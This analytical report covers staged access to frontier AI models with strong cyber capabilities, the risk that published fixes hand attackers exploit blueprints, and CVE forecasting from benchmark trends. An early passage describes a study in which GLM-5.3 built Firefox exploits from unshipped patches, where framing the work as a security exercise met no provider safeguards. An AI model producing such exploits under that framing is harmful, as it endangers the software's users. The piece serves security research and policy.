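Defenders who publish fixes during their head start also show attackers where the flaws are. Jim Reavis, head of the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, warned in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a patch gives an attacker "a complete blueprint" for an exploit.

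Anyone can see a fix to open-source software before users receive it, and Epoch AI tested whether an attacker could use AI to exploit that gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for each of the six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Anyone who opened the attacker's web page could have had files stolen without clicking on anything. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Epoch AI had presented the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

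The whole project cost over $100,000, because Epoch AI first had to build a realistic test environment and run preliminary experiments. An attacker starting from nothing might therefore pay far more than $1,000 for the first exploit. Attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla patched it in Firefox 159 after Epoch AI reported it, so the next exploit may be harder to build. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, partly because a stronger open model was due within days. Someone with a finished attack pipeline could swap that model in as easily as Mozilla swapped in Mythos Preview.

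Anthropic studied 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine from early 2026 and found that the median fix was public for 19 days before it shipped to users. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but an attacker who can build an exploit in two days still has up to five days to use it before the next update. Ament and colleagues advise defenders to keep a fix private until they are ready to ship it. An AI developer could make this a condition of early access to a new model.

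### Choosing the first group

To learn how people will use a model, a developer needs early users who are a cross-section of its future users, including some with poor procedures. Project Glasswing instead favoured organisations whose software everyone else depends on, a choice that protects the most people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the newer partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A programme like this provides little information about how careless or malicious users would behave.

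The developer should also ask whether an applicant can fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Companies that scanned their own code with Claude Security, a tool based on Anthropic's public models, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Open-source maintainers, by contrast, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May. Open-source projects may therefore need people as well as a model. In Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits checked every finding before passing it on and helped write the patches.

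Every organisation with access to the model is another place where somebody could steal or misuse it. Anthropic required the new partners to meet its security standards before they got access.

### Limiting users or limiting volume

Limiting who can use a model controls who can misuse it. Limiting how much they can use it does little against attackers, who may need only a single exploit, but it helps with trusted users, because the main problem with them is the amount of work they create for others.

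The first 50 partners found about 10,000 serious flaws in six weeks. If 150 new partners worked at the same rate, the six-week total would rise to 40,000. If the new partners started with a quarter of the computing budget and found a quarter as many flaws, the total would be only 17,500, and the developer could increase their budget as reviewers caught up. The first partners would probably be finding fewer flaws by then, because they would have cleared some of their backlog.

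If the developer keeps searching but slows its reports, as some maintainers asked Anthropic to do, the list of unreported flaws grows, and attackers may find some of them in the meantime. The developer could instead stop searching a project whose maintainers are overloaded and search one whose maintainers have time. It would then miss some dangerous flaws that the overloaded maintainers would have wanted to fix first, so a short search for the worst flaws may be a reasonable compromise.

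### What to measure before the next stage

The developer can compare the old and new models in the first users' pipelines, recording how many findings those users confirm, how many patches they ship and how long the oldest serious flaw has been waiting for a patch. If the first group does 10 per cent of the work in its field that is ready to move to the new model, and confirms 1,000 extra flaws a month, the remaining 90 per cent should produce about 9,000 more a month. That estimate will be too low if the first group's code had unusually few flaws, or too high if its engineers were unusually good.

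The developer also needs to record how many days each organisation takes to go from first access to full use. If one group takes less time than the group before it, the next stage will be more abrupt.

The developer has to keep logs to detect misuse, and customers may dislike this. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and acknowledged that this hurt its relations with customers.

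Outsiders want to check the results too. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic's update had already explained that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. A developer can still publish waiting times and the number of flaws at each step.

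### When to widen access

It is best to write down the conditions for each stage before opening the first one. Anthropic's one stated condition for a general release was stronger safeguards than any developer had. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed them. A week later, it released Fable 5, reporting that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal way around them. The work may well have been nearly finished on 2 June, but without a pass mark set in advance, outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards met the original condition or Anthropic had changed it.

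A developer could use three conditions:

- Outside testers have failed to find a general way around the safeguards in an agreed number of hours.
- The number of serious, unpatched flaws found by the current group has stopped growing.
- Users can go back to an older model if the developer has to withdraw the new one.

The second condition would probably have blocked the June expansion of Glasswing, since patching was so far behind. Blocking it might have been a mistake, because defenders would have lost time while rivals caught up. So the plan also needs a date after which waiting no longer helps. For a model announced in April, AISI's lag figure of four to seven months puts that date between August and November. GLM-5.3 arrived near the start of that period.

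Publishing a model's weights should have the strictest conditions of all, because it is the only stage that the developer can't undo.

### If a rival releases first

A rival's release changes the plan only to the extent that it changes what attackers can do. GPT-5.5 was a hosted model with safeguards, so it helped attackers less than its test scores suggest. But it gave ordinary users another strong model, which made Anthropic's later public release a smaller change for them. A developer in Anthropic's position could reasonably give more defenders access while still withholding the model from the general public.

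GLM-5.3 was a different case because attackers could run it themselves. Once a rival has released such a model, withholding a similar one from vetted defenders no longer keeps its capabilities from attackers, and it leaves the defenders worse equipped. The developer should then give access to every defender it can verify. The rival's release doesn't justify removing safeguards from the public version, especially if the developer's model is stronger.

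Governments may instead press developers to limit access. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview, around the time GPT-5.5 came out.

### Objections to staging

One objection is that staging favours large companies. IAPS noted that the first Glasswing partners were mainly information-technology firms. They seemed not to include makers of industrial control systems, such as Siemens and Rockwell, whose products run power grids and water plants. The full list was not public, so outsiders could not tell how much of the help reached open-source maintainers. The June expansion added power, water and healthcare organisations. But Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, and if the number is 200,000, the first 200 partners were one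 in a thousand.

Outsiders benefit when partners fix widely used software, as Firefox's users did. But partners don't fix a booking system that a hospital wrote for itself, so the objection is strongest for private and specialised code.

Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, argues that limits on access address the wrong problem, because what is now scarce is the capacity to check findings and handle patches. It also argues that a good harness brings other models close to the best ones. Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If so, the restrictions gave defenders little extra time, but also did little harm to the defenders they excluded. However, Mythos Preview's lead was much clearer in writing exploits than in finding flaws, so it made more sense to restrict exploit writing than the search for flaws.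 Anthropic could perhaps have let more defenders use the model in April just to find and patch flaws, although a model that can't prove a flaw with an exploit is less useful for checking reports.

Staging can also make later steps larger, because the developer keeps improving its models while most users wait. Programmers outside Glasswing never had Mythos Preview. On 9 June, they could go directly from Opus 4.8 to a Mythos-class model, at double the price. Anthropic had made this step smaller by releasing Opus 4.7 and 4.8 during the wait. Other developers could also release intermediate models while they hold back their best one.

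### Approval before release

The US government has already intervened in releases without a law written for the purpose. It placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Officials lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to work with them on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose them (Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

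Members of Congress have made several proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

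If regulators approve a model once for all users, every pipeline that is ready can switch to it that day. If they approve each stage separately, they can use results from the first group of users to decide about the next. They would also need to decide quickly, because a US law couldn't have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 in China, and a six-month review could last as long as the lead that American defenders have over attackers who use open models.

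## Forecasting real-world effects from benchmark gains

FIRST, an international association of computer-security response teams, publishes a yearly forecast of the number of new CVEs. Its 2026 forecast came out on 11 February, eight weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it is a test of how well specialists could anticipate AI-assisted bug hunting without knowing about the next model.

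### FIRST's forecast and its revision

Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs, meaning that FIRST thought the total was equally likely to fall above or below that number. The 90 per cent interval ran from 30,012 to 117,673. About 48,000 CVEs appeared in 2025.

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities for 2026 by 13 November. KIberblick reports that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which are based on the official CVE records, add up to 109,348 by 5 December.

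FIRST's model extrapolates from past publication records. DRJ's *FIRST releases 2026 vulnerability report projecting record breaking common vulnerabilities and exposures* (2026) reproduces FIRST's explanation that it designed the model to reflect the range of possible totals as well as a single best estimate. The interval extends further above the median than below it because FIRST considered large overshoots more likely than equally large shortfalls.

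The upper and lower limits each differ from the median by a factor of 1.98, so FIRST predicted that the total would probably be within a factor of two of the median. If we assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the forecast implied about a one in ten chance of a total above 100,000. If December matches November's daily pace, the year will end near 124,000, and the forecast implied about a one in 25 chance of a total that high.

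At that pace the total will pass the upper limit around 20 December. It has stayed within the interval for more than eleven months mainly because the interval was so wide. The lower end was 37 per cent below the previous year's total and the upper end was almost two and a half times that total, a range that is little help to a team deciding how many people to hire. But with a narrower interval around the same median, the total would have passed the upper limit months ago.

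In June, FIRST raised its central forecast for 2026 to about 66,000 CVEs (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). Jerry Gamblin, who co-wrote the forecast, had posted the calculation in early May. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) used exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. In the simplest version, each new estimate might be 0.3 times the latest value plus 0.7 times the previous estimate. Fuller versions also include a trend and seasonal patterns.

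Gamblin fitted the model to daily CVE counts from January 2020 to 30 April 2026. Growth had been fairly slow for most of that time, so the model projected 5,326 CVEs for May and 5,593 for November. The actual counts were 6,824 and 17,223. The year's total passed the revised forecast in mid-September.

A method like this cannot anticipate a cause that has hardly affected the data yet. The data ended three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when most of the flaws its partners were finding had not been published. Gamblin stated the main assumption, that organisations would go on publishing CVEs as they were in April. By the time FIRST announced the revision in mid-June, the May count was already 28 per cent above the projection.

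The announcement also included the claim that CVEs were running 46 per cent above the February forecast, but Gamblin had measured this against a yearly figure of 43,757, not the published median of 59,427. In the first four months, 20,293 CVEs appeared, close to a third of the published median (19,809). The published forecast was therefore almost exactly on course at the end of April, and nearly all of its error came later.

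### How much of the rise was backfilling?

An organisation can raise the CVE count by assigning CVE numbers to flaws that people already knew about. Gamblin attributes much of the early rise to this backfilling. GitHub, which assigns numbers for many open-source projects, published 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that nobody else has claimed, increased its count from 26 to 837.

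Together the two added 4,339 CVEs, almost the same as the net rise across all publishers in Epoch AI's data, because increases and decreases elsewhere roughly cancelled out. Many vulnerabilities also remain to be backfilled. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) reports that VulnDB, a private database, covers more than 116,000 vulnerabilities that have no CVE number. However, at least 4,000 of the CVEs published in 2025 did not represent distinct vulnerabilities.

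GitHub's staff describe a rise in incoming reports rather than backfilling. Madison Oliver Ficorilli, a GitHub manager quoted in Cyber Daily (2026), wrote on 4 April that the number of people reporting flaws had more than doubled, and that reports had quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) cites her statement that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3 per cent of them. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), private reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May.

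Old flaws that GitHub had already listed would not arrive as new private reports, so backfilling cannot explain the rise in those reports. It may still explain many of the CVEs, since not every report leads to a CVE.

Backfilling explains a much smaller share of the rise over the year as a whole, even on the assumption most favourable to Gamblin. If all 4,339 extra CVEs were backfilled, and the two organisations kept adding them at the same rate until the end of November, backfilling would have added about 11,900 CVEs. The total for those eleven months was 63,700 higher than in 2025, so backfilling would account for 19 per cent of the rise. It could account for more only if the rate of backfilling increased.

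In Epoch AI's data, the share of CVEs rated high or critical rose from 41 per cent in 2025 to 50 per cent in the first eleven months of 2026, so the new entries also don't seem to be a backlog of trivial old vulnerabilities. The organisations that publish CVEs supply most of these ratings themselves, and some may be too high.

We can't tell precisely how much of the rest is due to AI, because most CVE records don't list the tool that found the flaw. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers told The Register that AI was behind "a majority of what we're seeing", according to KIberblick. The CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic make up about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, so if Bressers is right, nearly all of the effect came from other people using AI models.

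The worldwide total fell slightly when Mythos Preview came out, from 5,923 in March to 5,649 in April, and then rose every month until November. The steepest rises, of about 25 per cent a month, came in July and August. The worldwide increase was gradual, even though the totals for single organisations such as Mozilla had jumped in April.

### What the cyber benchmarks foretold

In June Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Some are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Others use simulated networks or require the model to write an exploit for a known flaw. ExploitBench, for instance, uses 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and a model earns up to 16 points for each, depending on how much control it gains.

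No model has taken every test, so a plain average would favour models that had taken only easy ones. Epoch AI adapted the method of its general capabilities index, which gives each model an ability A and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This can put two models' abilities on one scale if they have scores on a few of the same tests, or if each shares some tests with a third model.

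The formula also explains saturation, the flattening of scores as models approach the maximum. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one more unit of ability raises its score by 23 points, to 73 per cent. A model already three units above the difficulty scores 95 per cent, and the same improvement in ability adds only 3 points, which could be mistaken for noise.

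Faulty tasks further lower the highest score a model can reach. Epoch AI estimates that about 5 per cent of the descriptions in CyberGym are too vague to use, so it treats 95 per cent as a perfect score. For ExploitGym it uses 65 per cent, because many of the software flaws probably can't be exploited in the required way.

In the first comparisons, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about equally good, partly because several of the tests were nearly saturated. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Project Glasswing's partners received was much stronger, and newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym were hard enough to show this.

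The best models' position on the index had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview reached in April a level that the earlier trend would have reached around November, which put it about 7 months ahead (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview's lead is a small jump by the measure AI Impacts uses, which expresses jumps in years of past progress.

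The index measures a model's skill at writing exploits better than its skill at finding flaws. Most of its tests describe the flaw to the model, or at least measure success by whether the model can exploit it. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Such a benchmark is hard to build because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, which makes it impossible to calculate the share a model has missed. But the CVE total depends on finding flaws, since a flaw can receive a CVE without an exploit.

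A forecast of CVEs based on the index would have been far too low. The yearly total grew by 20 per cent in 2025. Even if better AI models caused all of that growth, seven months of extra progress should raise the total by a factor of only 1.2^(7/12), or 1.11. Thirteen months, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would give 1.22. The monthly count tripled between April and November. The earlier relationship between AI progress and CVEs did not predict this because, until early 2026, most AI-written reports had not been worth a maintainer's time.

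Benchmarks are more informative about a single pipeline, but still imprecise. XBOW's gain on live targets with GPT-5 was somewhat larger than its benchmark gain. GPT-6 Cyber's gain in OpenAI's Linux pipeline was far larger than its gain on ExploitGym, though the two comparisons used different older models as baselines. A forecaster who sees a benchmark score rise by half should therefore allow for anything from a modest increase in a pipeline's output to a several-fold one.

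### From test scores to paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring an economic outcome. It gives AI agents freelance projects that people were paid to do, and records how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported 2.5 per cent for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

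The share of projects that clients hand to AI can differ from its score of 41.3 per cent, because clients don't know in advance which projects will succeed and somebody has to check every result. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $50 including the check. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. With a success rate of p, trying AI first costs 50 + 200 × (1 − p) dollars on average.

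| Success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Saving compared with the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $245 | −$45 |
| 21% | $208 | −$8 |
| 41.3% | $167 | $33 |

This client breaks even at 25 per cent. The first eightfold improvement in the success rate would not have changed what the client does, but the next doubling would. A client whose attempts and checks cost $100 breaks even at 50 per cent and would still hire the freelancer every time. To turn the index into a forecast of paid work, we would need to know how these costs vary across the market and how many clients have a way to send projects to an agent.

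A software team can measure the link between benchmark gains and accepted work. Suppose its last three model swaps raised its score on its own test tasks by 5, 8 and 10 points, and its accepted code changes then rose by 4, 10 and 12 per cent. That is 0.8 to 1.25 per cent more accepted changes for each point. If the next model scores 12 points higher in the same harness, the team can expect about 10 to 15 per cent more. Three swaps are a very small sample, but unlike public benchmark results, the data come from the team's own reviewers and code.

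### A forecasting procedure

The calculations for a single team and for a whole field can follow the same six steps.

1. Choose the outcome, the period and the count that will settle the matter. Google counted 5,045 disclosed vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig, a 2.1-fold rise. In Epoch AI's table the rise over the same months is 2.9-fold. The outcome should also match the decision. Gamblin expected GitHub to publish 7,773 CVEs from May to December, but only 47 that had known attacks or a high estimated chance of one, and a team planning urgent repairs cares about the 47.
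2. Estimate the gain, k, as the new model's output divided by the old model's in the harnesses that users run.
3. Apply the gain to the ready share, r. If the field produces B a month now, it could produce B × (1 + r(k − 1)).
4. Find the slowest later stage and estimate how much it can handle, C. Output is the smaller of the two numbers.
5. Put dates on the changes, including wider access to existing models and the delay before results show up in the chosen count.
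6. Work out a second scenario in which the old trend simply continues, and give each scenario a weight.

The sixth step guards against overconfidence in the first five. A forecaster who has just estimated a large gain in some detail will tend to forget how often the real effect is small.

### The CVE total as seen from June 2026

In mid-June a forecaster could have applied these steps to the number of CVEs that would be published in 2026. By Epoch AI's count, 27,088 had appeared by the end of May, 6,824 of them in May alone, so B is 6,824. (The counts come from the December version of the table. The version available in June may have differed slightly.)

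A gain of k = 5 is reasonable because it is close to the rise in Mozilla's fixes in April. It is well below the speed-up that several Glasswing partners reported, but those early partners were probably better prepared than most.

The ready share, r, is a guess. This estimate assumes r is 0.1 in June and July, for the first partners and organisations like them. Anthropic admitted about 150 more partners on 2 June, and if they needed two months to build their pipelines, r might rise to 0.3 in August. IAPS predicted that Chinese models could match Mythos Preview by November, so r might reach 0.5 then. With these values, the field could produce 9,554 CVEs a month in June and July, 15,013 from August and 20,472 from November.

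The later stages could not keep up with that. In May, Anthropic had named people's capacity to check and fix flaws as the bottleneck, and OpenUK notes that GitHub was receiving more than it could review. If a queue was already forming, the growth in published CVEs from January to May, 12 per cent a month, shows roughly how fast people could expand the later stages. At that rate, the limit would be 7,643 published CVEs in June, rising to 13,469 in November.

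The pipelines could produce more than this limit in every month, so the guesses about k and r don't affect the result. When models can suddenly find more, the amount people publish still rises steadily.

In the trend scenario, the surge ends in May and growth returns to its 2025 rate of about 1.5 per cent a month. Garrity raised this possibility in May, writing that the higher volumes might be a temporary surge while people ran new models on old code. The forecaster has no good reason to prefer either scenario, so gives each a weight of one half.

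| Month in 2026 | FIRST's revision | Trend scenario | Step scenario | Equal mix | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 5,498 | 6,926 | 7,643 | 7,285 | 7,815 |
| July | 5,761 | 7,030 | 8,560 | 7,795 | 9,756 |
| August | 5,499 | 7,136 | 9,587 | 8,362 | 12,252 |
| September | 5,736 | 7,243 | 10,738 | 8,991 | 14,922 |
| October | 5,784 | 7,351 | 12,026 | 9,689 | 17,001 |
| November | 5,593 | 7,462 | 13,469 | 10,466 | 17,223 |
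| January to November | 59,489 | 70,236 | 89,112 | 79,674 | 106,057 |
| Error | −44% | −34% | −16% | −25% | |

The mix gives about 91,000 for the whole year, which is closer than FIRST's revision but still a quarter too low by the end of November.

Part of the procedure's advantage comes from the May figure, which FIRST's model didn't have. A forecast that every later month would equal May would have been 36 per cent too low, already better than the revision. With data only to April, as FIRST had, the procedure gives 70,400 for January to November, which is 34 per cent too low and about ten percentage points better than FIRST.

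Hindsight may account for some of that too. Anyone who builds such a forecast in December knows that the total soared, and can unintentionally choose assumptions that lead there. The 12 per cent growth rate is the most suspect, since it depends on starting in January. Growth over the year to May was only 4.6 per cent a month, and using that rate would have made the mix 31 per cent too low. Keeping the original growth rate but giving the step scenario a weight of a quarter instead of a half would have made it 29 per cent too low. All these versions were more accurate than the revision, but none would have prepared anyone for 17,000 CVEs in a month.

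The two scenarios also make a poor interval, since the real total was above both. FIRST's February interval did better by this measure. If the forecaster had applied that interval's factor of two to only the seven months still unknown in June, the range for the year would have been about 59,000 to 154,000, which includes the probable total of 124,000.

The largest mistake was the limit assumed for the later stages. At a forum on 30 July (CVE Program, 2026), Ben Edwards of Empirical Security argued that discoveries become CVEs only after human review and coordination. That supports assuming some limit, and participants reported that automation had so far brought them little relief. But Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80 per cent of the AI-generated fixes he described needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. Where reviewers mostly approve what they are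 given, capacity can grow much faster than a team can hire. An organisation can also publish a CVE before a fix exists, so the CVE count was never as tightly limited as the number of patches.

The limit may have started to restrict growth in the autumn. Growth slowed from 22 per cent in September to 14 per cent in October and 1 per cent in November. November was also a weak month in 2025, when the count fell by 29 per cent from October, so the pause could be seasonal.

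### A forecast for early 2027

A forecast made before the outcome is known is a fairer test. In February 2026, FIRST published a median forecast of 51,018 CVEs for the whole of 2027. At November's daily pace, that many will appear by the end of March.

Starting from November's 17,223 CVEs, the trend scenario gives about 54,000 for January to March 2027, and growth of 12 per cent a month gives about 73,000. Weighting the two scenarios equally gives about 63,000. The faster scenario is plausible partly because Anthropic's shorter disclosure deadlines apply to reports sent from January onward, so some CVEs should be published earlier.

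We can base the range on the size of the earlier error. From June to November, the real count was 1.5 times the count predicted from the mix, and applying that factor in either direction gives 42,000 to 95,000. Epoch AI's monthly table will show the actual total in April. A total below 42,000 would suggest that the backlog of old flaws is running out or that publishers have started refusing reports. A total above 95,000 would suggest that organisations have automated much of the checking and that human review no longer limits the rate.
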